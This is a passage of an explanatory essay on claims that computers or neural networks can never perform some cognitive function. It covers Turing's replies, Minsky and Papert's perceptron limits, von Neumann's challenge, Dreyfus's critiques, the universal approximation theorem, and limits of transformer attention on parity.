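# Claims that a computer or neural network can never perform a cognitive function, and why they are hard to support

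## The claim, the machines it concerns and the puzzle it raises

An impossibility claim holds that some class of machines can never perform a given cognitive function, however anyone programs or trains them. People have made such claims about mechanical automata, digital computers, early neural networks and, most recently, the language models behind chatbots. The British mathematician Alan Turing described their general form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His opponents would grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far, he wrote, "but you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He noted that people usually offered no support for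 these claims, and suspected that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, each built for a very limited purpose.

Claims of this form are older than the computer. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher René Descartes wrote that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said in its presence, which even the dullest person can do (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*). People have also made such claims about machines that Turing did not know. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, showed that a certain simple neural network, whose detectors each cover only a small patch of a picture, can never determine whether all the parts of a figure are connected. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a language model will always hallucinate on some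 queries, however large or well trained it becomes, meaning that it will give a false answer as though it were true.

Support for these claims varies a good deal. Turing's opponents mostly just asserted theirs. Minsky and Papert proved theirs for a device they had defined exactly. The 2025 paper contains a much broader proof, but that proof depends on a set of correct answers that someone can define independently of all the models.

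### The machines

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with finite sets of states and rules and an unlimited tape. The tape is divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and the machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine what it writes on the square, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* uses the sum 3 + 4 as an example. Each number is written with one extra 1, so that zero also has a mark. The tape therefore starts with four 1s for 3, then a 0, then five 1s for 4. The machine erases the first 1, moves right to the 0 between the two blocks, and changes it to a 1. It then returns to the left end and erases another 1, leaving an unbroken row of eight 1s, which represents 7. The machine can do this with four working states, and none of its rules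 refers to addition.

Nobody can build an unlimited tape. The definition allows one, and sets no limit on time, so that no task counts as uncomputable merely because the machine ran out of memory or time. A task can therefore be computable in this sense and still need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

Unlike an adding machine, which does one job, a universal machine can do the job of any other Turing machine once somebody writes a description of that machine on its tape. Turing gave a simple example of a device that a computer could copy: a wheel that turns a third of the way round every second unless someone sets a lever to stop it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. A small table describes the device by giving the next position for each current position and lever setting. A computer with that table in its memory can work out when the lamp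 will light by looking up one entry after another, and with a different table it can copy a different device. Turing concluded that, speed apart, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new computing task, because one digital computer can do them all with a different program for each.

A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can. Everyday software can have this property. According to Microsoft, Excel's formula language gained it with a feature announced in December 2020 that lets users define functions that can call themselves.

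Neural networks start from a different idea, weighing evidence. A perceptron, a type of machine Frank Rosenblatt pioneered in the 1950s, checks an input for several simple features, multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert illustrate this with a seesaw that has seven equally spaced places for pebbles. If the places are numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, place *i* has the weight *i* − 4, so the weights run from −3 at the left end to 3 at the right. The threshold is 0. Pebbles at places 1, 6 and 7 give −3 + 2 + 3 = 2, which exceeds 0, so the perceptron outputs "yes", correctly indicating that the seesaw will tip to the right.

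A multilayer network feeds the outputs of one row of such units into another row. A network with two layers can detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, which a single-layer perceptron cannot do. The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* list this limit among the proved results. In the first of the two layers, one unit outputs "yes" if at least one switch is on, and another outputs "yes" only if both are. The unit in the second layer gives the "at least one" output a weight of 1 and the "both" output a weight of −1, and its threshold is one half. The total exceeds one half only when exactly one switch is on. Minsky and Papert nevertheless recorded their "intuitive judgment" in 1969 that the extension to several layers was "sterile". Their theorems did not depend on this opinion, which O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the greatest misjudgment in the history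 of modern technology.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a multilayer network that works on text. It cuts the text into pieces, usually words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. Each layer revises these lists using information from other places in the text, and after the last layer the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The number of layers is fixed, so the network goes through the same number of stages to produce the next piece whether the question is easy or hard.

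A chain of thought gives the model more stages to work with. Before it answers, the model writes out intermediate steps and reads each one back as it produces the next. Asked for 17 × 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two to get 408. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), even GPT-3, a transformer from 2020, could solve the kind of mathematics problems found in school exams by writing out steps like these.

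Nobody wrote a multiplication routine for GPT-3. Turing defined programming a machine to do something as putting the right table of instructions into it, so somebody has to know what the instructions should be. One could program the seesaw perceptron by entering its seven weights by hand. To train it from data instead, one would start with arbitrary weights, show it arrangements of pebbles along with the right answers, and adjust the weights slightly each time it gave a wrong answer. The makers of language models do something similar on an enormous scale, using the next piece of a text as the right answer.

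Turing estimated that about sixty people, each writing roughly a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to program a machine that could hold its own in conversation. He proposed instead to build a "child machine" and teach it, and he expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. An impossibility claim therefore has to rule out anything training might produce, as well as anything a programmer might write.

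### What a cognitive function is

A cognitive function is something a mind does that we can describe by its inputs and outputs. Addition, for example, takes two numbers and gives their sum, and translation takes a sentence in one language and gives a sentence with the same meaning in another. Such a description leaves out how the mind gets from input to output. The theory of computation likewise concerns what a machine can compute, whatever method it uses, so results about Turing machines can at least bear on whether a computer could perform a given cognitive function.

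Turing had a further reason to look only at questions and answers. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides their looks and voices.

The function needs to be described with care, though. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. A machine meant to add should never give that answer, but one meant to answer sums the way a person does should occasionally make such a mistake. These are different functions, and a proof that machines can or cannot perform one does not show whether they can perform the other.

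Some of the items on Turing's list also fit the definition better than others. A judge can tell from a machine's behavior whether it uses words properly, but enjoying strawberries and cream depends largely on what goes on inside, and a machine might eat and praise them without enjoying them. Many familiar claims could be about either behavior or what goes on inside. Someone who says that no machine can understand a poem may be predicting that it will fail when people question it about the poem, or may be conceding that it will answer every question well but denying that this amounts to understanding. How machines behave is good evidence about the prediction, but hardly any evidence about the denial.

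### The puzzle

When humans can perform a cognitive function, anyone who claims that no machine can perform it needs to explain how humans do so, since humans are made of matter that obeys physical laws. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) starts from the same point about language. If physicalism is true, meaning that everything in the world is physical, then the Earth is a physical system that produced organisms with human-level language through a physical process.

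The more machines a claim covers, the harder it is to explain how brains do what those machines supposedly cannot. Minsky and Papert had little trouble explaining this for their claim. The most advanced animals can see whether a figure is connected, so if the receptor cells in an animal's visual system each respond only to a small patch, its brain must do more with their signals than add them up. The puzzle also arose over learning. Minsky and Papert held that a machine learns quickly only if it already has a good deal of structure, and they themselves raised the objection that people look like universal learning machines. They answered that brains and cultures supply a great deal of structure, and that people take years to become such good learners. Both replies rely on the brain being a different sort of machine from the one under criticism. Defenders of a claim about every possible computer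 cannot give that reply, and they and their critics have four answers to choose from.

- Humans do not really do X. They do something that resembles it, or they do it only some of the time, and a computer might match that. Turing's short reply to the objection that certain questions must defeat any given machine was of this kind: nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.
- Humans do X by means of physics that no computer reproduces. The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known defender of this view. As Guerzhoy reads him, human thought may well be a computation in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out.
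- Humans do X by means of something non-physical. Substance dualists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, hold that thinking belongs to an immaterial substance that somehow combines with a body. In the theological version that Turing discussed, God gives immortal souls to people and not to machines.
- A computer can do X too, and the impossibility claim is false. This was Turing's own view of conversation. He was careful to say that he meant some imaginable computer, and not the ones that existed in 1950.

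Only the appeals to special physics and to an immaterial mind would let people do X while computers can't. On the other two answers, either both can do X or neither really does.

The puzzle also supplies a test for arguments. An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false, and the technique is to point this out. *Proving Too Much* (Alexander, 2013) applies it to the argument that you cannot be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning, you could not disbelieve in Bigfoot either, since nobody can disprove his existence. The comparison does not settle whether atheism is correct, but it shows that this argument against it must have gone wrong somewhere, without anyone having to find the faulty step.

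When an argument that computers can never do X also leads to a plainly false conclusion, that conclusion is usually that humans cannot do X. For example, one argument says that a computer cannot add because none of its rules understands addition. No nerve cell understands addition either, yet people can add, so the argument fails whether or not computers can. Its defender can try to rescue it with an extra premise that is true of machines but not of brains. Someone who believes in an immaterial mind already has such a premise, since on that view the nerve cells never did the adding. A defender who thinks that people are wholly physical has to find some other difference between a brain and a computer and explain why it matters for adding.

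## What "can never" means, and what a precise claim must state

"GPT-2 cannot add" and "no language model can ever add" may sound like a weaker and a stronger version of the same claim, but they need different kinds of evidence. GPT-2 is one model, which OpenAI released in 2019, and anyone can test it by giving it sums. The claim about all language models covers far more. Write M(*a*, *n*, *D*, *t*) for the machine that somebody gets by building a network of design *a* and size *n*, training it on the data *D* and letting it run for *t* steps. If X is the cognitive function in question, the claim is:

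*For every a, n, D and t, the machine M(a, n, D, t) does not perform X.*

A thousand failed machines would not prove this claim, because it is false if the machine performs X for even one choice of *a*, *n*, *D* and *t*.

People who say "never" often have unstated limits in mind, such as the amount of text on the internet or the electricity a country can generate. A claim with such limits is easier to defend, but cheaper hardware or a better training method could make it false. The claim must also state how well the system has to perform, because adding without mistakes is a different function from adding as well as a person does.

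### How the burden grows

One model's failure does not show that every model of its kind will fail. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2 gave wrong completions to "Three plus five equals". They concluded, as Guerzhoy recounts, that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone. The wrong completions were good evidence about GPT-2 but poor evidence about other language models. GPT-3, a much larger model that appeared the same year, could do such sums.

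A claim about a whole design needs an argument that holds however the model is trained. Such arguments exist for simple designs. An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, picks the next character using only the *n* − 1 characters before it. If *n* is 5, it uses four. The prompts "1002222+2222=" and "3002222+2222=" end in the same four characters, so the model has to treat them alike, even though one answer begins with 1 and the other with 3. A model with a larger *n* fails in the same way on longer numbers. As Guerzhoy notes, no n-gram model with a fixed *n* can therefore add every pair of whole numbers.

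In his reading, the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and three colleagues coined for language models in 2021, relies on a comparison with n-gram models. But the proof about adding depends on the model seeing only a few characters. Extending the proof to transformers requires showing that transformers share this limitation or have another with the same effect.

A claim about all neural networks has to cover designs that nobody has invented yet. A claim about all computers has to cover every program, whether or not it resembles a neural network. Tests of existing systems therefore do little to support either claim. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. He concludes that there is no known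 logical or mathematical reason to think that AI will not succeed, though this does not show that it will.

### Five readings of one sentence

Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models into five categories, according to the kind of limit each is based on. He applies the categories to producing language as well as a human does, but they also work for narrower functions. For example, if reasoning means judging whether a conclusion follows from some premises, "language models cannot reason" could mean any of the following.

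| Kind of limit | What the sentence would mean | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Not computable | No program of any kind gives the right verdict in every case. | A mathematical proof, and evidence that people do give the right verdict in every case |
| Intractable | Some program gives the right verdicts, but every such program takes far too long. | A proof that covers the cases people can handle |
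| Unlearnable | A fast program exists, but a language model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. | A proof, or strong evidence, about how much data the training would need |
| Beyond representational capacity | No setting of a language model's weights gives the right verdicts. | A proof that covers every setting, like the one about n-gram models |
| Category error | Reasoning is not a computational process, so even perfect verdicts would not amount to reasoning. | A philosophical account of what reasoning is |

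The sentence is true on one strict reading. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing each proved that no program can tell, for all premises and conclusions in a standard logical notation, whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But nobody has shown that people can do this, so the result does not establish a difference between people and machines.

Proofs of intractability have a similar weakness. They usually concern the hardest cases, and a program that would need centuries to solve the hardest puzzle of a given length might quickly solve the ones people encounter. They also tend to assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though a solution is easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments he can state exactly are far from proof, usually because of this gap between the hardest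 and the typical cases, or because cognitive science does not yet describe the human ability well enough. He does not think that category-error arguments can be stated mathematically.

Real arguments are often as ambiguous as the sample sentence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that human-level language requires reasoning with symbols, and that language models cannot do this. Guerzhoy takes this as a claim about representational capacity if Marcus meant current designs, and about intractability if he meant neural networks of any size. These claims call for different replies; someone could answer the one about current designs by inventing a new design.

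Guerzhoy also separates definite claims from hedged ones in the categories "not computable" and "intractable". Asserting that reasoning is intractable requires a proof, while saying that it may be intractable is a conjecture. He counts an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor as hedged. Fodor held that human thinking requires a solution to the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out what an event changes and what it leaves unchanged. That problem is intractable in general, but Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so a machine might not always need an exact solution either.

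Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments are about learning. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun can be read as arguing that human-level language requires a world model (an internal representation of how the world works) and that language models lack one. Guerzhoy replies that a large enough network could probably represent a world model. He relies on universal approximation, the property that a large enough network of a given type can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded domain. It remains unclear whether a network can learn a world model from text.

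This finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy classifies claims. When someone denies that a language model contains a certain mechanism, he treats the denial by default as a claim about learning. A sceptic might reply that the claim was about the design itself, but would then need an argument that covers every setting of the weights.

### The demand for a precise description

In the 1940s some mathematicians thought they could answer impossibility claims in general by asking the critic exactly what the machine could not do. This answer grew out of work on nerve cells. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) treated a nerve cell as a switch that either fires or does not, and showed how to turn certain descriptions of behaviour into networks of such cells.

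One of their examples is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for only a moment feels hot, while one that stays longer feels cold. They expressed this in two rules:

- The cell for felt heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier.
- The cell for felt cold fires if the cold receptor fired both one step and two steps earlier.

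Each "or", "and" and "but not" corresponds to a cell with suitable connections, and extra cells add the delays. If the cold receptor fires for a single step, only the heat cell responds. If it fires for longer, the cold cell responds first.

The mathematician John von Neumann discussed this work in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena on 20 September 1948. People had often claimed that the human nervous system does things too complicated for any ordinary mechanism, and had tried to name examples. He thought that the theorem "puts an end to this". He said that anything that can be described completely and unambiguously in words can be done by some finite network of these cells.

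A more famous version comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who attended a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton, also in 1948. According to Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003), someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann asked to be told precisely what a machine cannot do, and promised, "then I can always make a machine which will do just that!" The wording is second-hand, from a book published 55 years after the talk, but the idea fits the Pasadena lecture well.

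Von Neumann's lesson is broader than the theorem. McCulloch and Pitts proved their result only for descriptions that meet certain conditions, and they noted that a network without a tape can compute only some of what a Turing machine can. For example, the task of repeating a list of digits backwards, however long the list is, can be described clearly and completely. But a finite network has a finite number of states, so some lists will be too long for it to remember. With a tape to write on, such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can.

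Even a Turing machine cannot do everything that people can describe, because people can describe a result without describing any way to reach it. "Say of any program whether it will ever stop" is precise, but no Turing machine can do it for every program. Jaynes allowed for this by excepting operations that we cannot describe in detail and operations that would never finish. He then dismissed worries about undecidable problems on the grounds that the human brain "does it", but nobody has shown that a brain can solve those problems either. Von Neumann's promise holds when the critic's description includes a method that always finishes, or when the task has only finitely many cases.

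### A conversation of limited length

Typed conversation has finitely many possible cases if its length is limited. Suppose people type with 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a space, and no exchange runs past 1,000 characters. There are 27^*k* possible texts of length *k*, so the total for all lengths from 0 to 1,000 is (27^1001 − 1)/26, or about 2.4 × 10^1431 texts.

A finite table could list every one of these texts along with the reply that a certain person would give to it. A program that finds the right row and prints the reply would respond exactly as the person does. A Turing machine can hold any finite table, so the person's pattern of replies is computable, however witty or profound the replies are. Nobody has to know the replies or how the person thinks of them, because a function is computable if a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone could ever write it.

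People do not always give the same reply to the same words, but the table can allow for that. Each row can contain the whole conversation so far, not just the latest remark. If the person might give several replies, the row can list each one with its probability, and the program can pick one at random using those probabilities. If earlier conversations matter too, the length limit can be raised to cover a lifetime of conversation. The table would be enormous but still finite.

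A defender of the impossibility claim could object that human abilities have no such limit, since somebody who knows how to add can in principle add numbers of any length. That is a reasonable way to describe an ability, but it applies to an idealised person who never dies or runs out of paper. Everything that real people type in their lifetimes would fit into a finite table.

No one could build even the table for 1,000 characters, because it would have vastly more rows than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Faster processing would not help. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), cites an estimate by H. J. Bremermann that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits a second for each gram of its mass. At that rate, a computer as heavy as the Earth would process fewer than 10^92 bits in a billion years.

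A human brain weighs less than two kilograms and can hold a conversation, so it must use a method far more compact than looking up replies in a table. Critics can still dispute whether a computer of realistic size could use an equally compact method, and whether training could find it. They can also argue that giving the right replies is not the same as understanding. But they cannot claim that a person's replies in conversations of limited length are uncomputable.

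### Skills that nobody has put into rules

Von Neumann saw a case in which the demand for a description might fail. A triangle with three straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their outlines or consist only of shading. As the list of cases grows, it becomes less clear what belongs on it. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, which is seeing that one thing looks like another. He thought the simplest description of visual analogy might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain. In that case, he said, the theorem of McCulloch and Pitts would be of no further use.

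A wiring diagram would still be a description that a machine might follow, so von Neumann had not found something machines cannot do. But his warning weakens the challenge he gave at Princeton. A critic who cannot say precisely what machines lack may not be confused, since some abilities may have no description short enough for anyone to give. The founders of AI were more hopeful. In 1955 they proposed a summer research project based on the conjecture, which Rapaport quotes, that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

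Turing discussed a related objection, the argument from informality of behaviour, which holds that people cannot be machines because no set of rules could tell them what to do in every situation. For example, a driver can follow the rule of stopping at a red light and going at a green one, but that rule does not cover a fault that makes both light up at once. Stopping may be safest, but it could cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that no set of rules could cover every situation, but he thought the argument confuses rules of conduct, which people know and act on, with laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A machine has to obey laws of behaviour, but it does not need a complete set of rules of conduct.

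He added that we could never search long enough to be sure that people obey no such laws. As evidence he offered a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given any sixteen-figure number, it replied with another. Although the program followed rules, he defied anyone to learn enough about them from its replies to predict the next one.

Turing wanted sceptics to show that complete laws of behaviour do not exist. Dreyfus asked why the burden of proof should fall on them, since nobody had shown that such laws do exist. He granted that the body obeys physics, and that a computer could in principle solve the equations that describe a nervous system. But AI researchers were instead looking for rules for handling facts and words, and he saw no reason in physics to expect that such rules exist for everything people do.

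Even when a rule describes a skill correctly, it may not explain how anyone performs it. Dreyfus's example is riding a bicycle. A rule can describe what a successful rider does, which is to steer along a series of curves, each with a curvature inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Riders do not consciously follow this rule, and Dreyfus saw no reason to suppose they follow it unconsciously. They may just shift their weight when they start to fall.

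He thought the same was true of language. In a conversation about promising authors, someone might remark that "the idea is in the pen". Listeners notice that this is odd but still understand it. He argued that a machine with rules about which objects fit into pig pens, playpens and fountain pens would have to reject the sentence or guess. If someone replied that a further rule covers odd uses of "in", a critic could respond with an odder sentence.

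In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay on the website Daily Papert, the mathematician Seymour Papert, co-author of *Perceptrons*, accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do the job as a reason to believe that none could. The charge is partly fair, because the pen example shows that a few obvious rules fail, which doesn't establish that every possible program would. Today's language models handle such a sentence easily. But no programmer wrote them a rule for it, which also supports Dreyfus's suspicion that writing rules by hand was the wrong approach.

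### Machines that learn without a description

The programmer of Turing's child machine specifies how the machine learns and does not have to describe the skill it will be taught. Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to determine everything it will ever do and so should not change. He answered that the rules governing learning stay fixed, while learning changes lesser rules that apply only temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, the procedure for adjusting the weights stays fixed while the weights change.

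Dreyfus came to accept much of this. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart suggested that common sense is mostly know-how, meaning knowledge of what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn how they typically behave, and how to respond, without acquiring any theory of them. The brothers thought neural networks might show that intelligent behaviour does not require a theory of the world, but they left open how much everyday intelligence a network could capture.

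Four years later, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) set out the difficulties more fully in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. They point out that a trained network has to respond sensibly to cases it has never seen, and its training examples do not settle what a sensible response is. Someone continuing the sequence 1, 2, 4 might say 8, because each number is double the one before, or 7, because the steps grow by one, and both answers fit the numbers given. Likewise, two networks can give the same answers on every training example and completely different answers on new ones, depending on details such as their starting weights.

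They illustrate the danger with a story they call a legend. The army trained an early network to spot tanks hidden among trees, using photographs of a wood with and without tanks. The network did well, even on photographs it had not seen in training, but it failed totally when the researchers took new ones. Somebody noticed that the original pictures with tanks dated from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Whether or not this happened, it shows how a machine trained on examples can learn something other than what its teachers had in mind.

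If this argument proved that machines can never learn such skills, it would also prove that children can't. Children also learn from a limited number of examples that fit many different rules, and they mostly end up agreeing with other people about new cases. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that people agree because they start with similar brains and grow up in similar societies, and that experts in a field also begin with similar lessons. They concluded that a network would have to share much of this, including the brain's size, architecture and initial connections, to share our sense of which generalisations are appropriate.

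That conclusion is open to question, since a network might reach the same judgments from a different starting point, for instance by learning from far more examples than any child sees. It is also not an impossibility claim. The brothers saw no obvious theoretical reason why a network could not master chess, though they thought the practical problems were immense. They saw little reason for optimism about general artificial intelligence in the coming century. Twenty years after *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus was arguing mainly about what a network could learn and from what kind of experience.

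## What universality guarantees, and the limits of perceptrons and transformers

A network can learn a skill only if some setting of its weights produces that skill. Mathematicians have proved many theorems about when such a setting exists. Some establish limits, showing that no network of a certain kind can do a particular task, whatever its weights are. Others guarantee that a suitable network exists for every task in some very large class. People cite both kinds in arguments about what machines can never do, often leaving out the conditions that the proofs need.

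### Exclusive-or

The simplest limit concerns a single threshold unit with two inputs. Exclusive-or is the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the switches, each 0 or 1. A threshold unit has a weight for each switch, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and a threshold *θ*, and it answers "yes" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ exceeds *θ*. To compute exclusive-or it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

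- Both off, answer "no": 0 ≤ *θ*
- Only the first on, answer "yes": *w*₁ > *θ*
- Only the second on, answer "yes": *w*₂ > *θ*
- Both on, answer "no": *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

Adding the second and third inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. The first requires *θ* to be non-negative, so 2*θ* is at least *θ*, and therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. This contradicts the fourth inequality. No weights satisfy all four inequalities, so no training procedure could find any.

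The two-layer network described in the first section overcomes this limitation. Both units in its first layer, called hidden units, can give each input a weight of 1. With a threshold of ½, the first detects "at least one", and with a threshold of 1½, the second detects "both". The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and gives "yes" when the result exceeds ½.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | At least one | Both | Sum at the output | Answer |
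|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The same trick works for parity, the task of saying whether an odd number of *n* switches are on. The network has *n* hidden units. The first fires when at least one switch is on, the second when at least two are, and so on, and their output weights alternate between 1 and −1. If *k* switches are on, the first *k* hidden units fire, and their weights add up to 1 when *k* is odd and 0 when it is even. Each *n* needs its own network, though, because a network built for ten switches has no input for an eleventh.

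### Minsky and Papert's notion of order

Minsky and Papert studied a stronger machine than the single unit above. Their perceptron still has only one layer of trainable weights, but each detector that feeds it can take input from several points of a picture. They defined the order of a task as the smallest number *k* for which a perceptron can do the task with detectors that each take input from at most *k* points. The seesaw has order 1. Exclusive-or has order 2, because a perceptron can compute it with the addition of one detector connected to both switches.

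Parity on *n* points has order *n*, so at least one detector must depend on all *n* points. To see why, suppose that a perceptron with detectors of at most *k* points computes parity. Let *P*(*m*) be the average of its weighted sums over all pictures with exactly *m* points on. Every one of these sums exceeds the threshold when *m* is odd and none does when *m* is even, so *P*(*m*) exceeds the threshold only when *m* is odd.

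The proportion of these pictures in which two given points are both on is *m*(*m* − 1)/*n*(*n* − 1), a polynomial in *m* of degree 2. In general, a detector that looks at *k* points adds a polynomial of degree at most *k* to the average, so *P* also has degree at most *k*. But *P* has to be low at 0, high at 1, low at 2 and so on up to *n*, so it crosses the level between low and high *n* times. A polynomial that does this has degree at least *n*, so *k* is at least *n*.

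Connectedness is hard for a similar reason. One example is a figure with three long horizontal lines, one above another. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line, and another stroke does the same at the right end. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is disconnected, and if both go down, the top line is. The figure is connected only when the strokes go in different directions, so recognizing connectedness here again requires computing exclusive-or.

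If the lines are too long for any detector to cover both ends, the perceptron's total is one amount that depends on the left stroke plus another that depends on the right. To classify all four figures correctly, the totals for the two connected figures must add up to more than twice the threshold, and those for the two disconnected figures to no more than twice the threshold. This is impossible, because both pairs contain the same four amounts and so have equal sums. Minsky and Papert also showed that detectors limited to a fixed number of scattered points fail once pictures are large enough, since the order of connectedness grows without limit as pictures get larger.

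These limits do not apply to a perceptron with a second trainable layer. Minsky and Papert conjectured that extending perceptrons to several layers would prove "sterile", but they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this. Later writers often summarised the book as showing that neural networks cannot compute exclusive-or, which is true only of networks with one layer. In 1969 researchers lacked a good way to train the hidden layer. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error, and used it to train networks on exclusive-or and small parity problems. Minsky and Papert replied in a new edition two years later that success on small examples did not show that the method would work on large ones. Their doubt about training was reasonable at the time, but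 no theorem in the book settled it.

### The universal approximation theorem

A network with one hidden layer can do far more than parity. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that networks of S-shaped units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved it for a wider class of units. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the theorem in a sharper form, which other mathematicians proved a few years later:

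*Let σ be a continuous function from the real numbers to the real numbers. Then σ is not a polynomial if and only if, for all whole numbers n and m, every compact subset K of* ℝⁿ*, every continuous function f from K to* ℝᵐ *and every ε > 0, there are a whole number k, a k × n matrix A, a vector b of k numbers and an m × k matrix C such that*

sup over *x* in *K* of ‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖ < *ε*, where *g*(*x*) = *C* · *σ*(*Ax* + *b*).

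Here *g* is the network, with *k* hidden units. *A* holds their weights, *b* shifts their inputs as a threshold would, *σ* is the function each unit applies to its total input, and *C* holds the output weights. A compact set, such as all pictures whose pixels have a brightness from 0 to 1, is bounded and includes its edges. The theorem guarantees that for any error *ε*, however small, a network with enough hidden units can stay within *ε* of *f* everywhere on *K*.

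For example, a staircase can approximate *x*² for *x* between 0 and 1. It starts at a height of 0.01, and 49 threshold units each add 0.02, the first when *x*² reaches 0.02, the second when it reaches 0.04, and so on. The staircase is never more than 0.01 from the true curve, and steep S-shaped units can approximate its jumps as closely as needed. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 499 units. This method becomes impractical with many inputs, because dividing each pixel's range into ten parts gives a grid of 10^1000 cells for a thousand-pixel picture. Better-designed networks can be far smaller for functions with a convenient structure, but the theorem sets no limit on the number of units, *k*.

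The theorem also guarantees nothing about inputs outside *K*. At *x* = 10 the staircase network still outputs 0.99, but the correct value is 100. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem is an existence result, so it leaves open whether training on finite data will ever find the right *A*, *b* and *C*. Although they believe that human-level artificial intelligence is mathematically impossible, they accept that representational capacity is not the bottleneck. Their case rests on whether human behaviour is a stable function and whether anyone could learn it from data.

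The theorem also fixes the number of inputs, *n*, a restriction that matters for language. It therefore covers sums of ten-digit numbers but does not show that a single network can add numbers of every length. A person who knows how to add uses the same method for numbers of any length, and so does the Turing machine that added 3 and 4.

### What attention does to a long input

A transformer can process inputs of different lengths with a single set of weights because it uses a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, the network scores every position it can attend to, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. In soft attention, the kind used in practice, a position with score *s* gets a weight proportional to *e*^*s*, so every position gets some weight. Hard attention, a simplification often used in theoretical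 work, gives all the weight to the highest score.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) asked whether such a network can compute parity in one pass. He was interested in parity because it comes up in language. For example, working out whether "not not not true" is true means deciding whether the number of "not"s is odd.

Transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. Hahn showed that one can set a small fraction of the input digits so that the first layer ignores almost all the others. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on no more than a fixed number of the remaining digits, however long the input is. If the input is long enough, changing one of the other remaining digits therefore leaves the output the same, even though it changes the parity.

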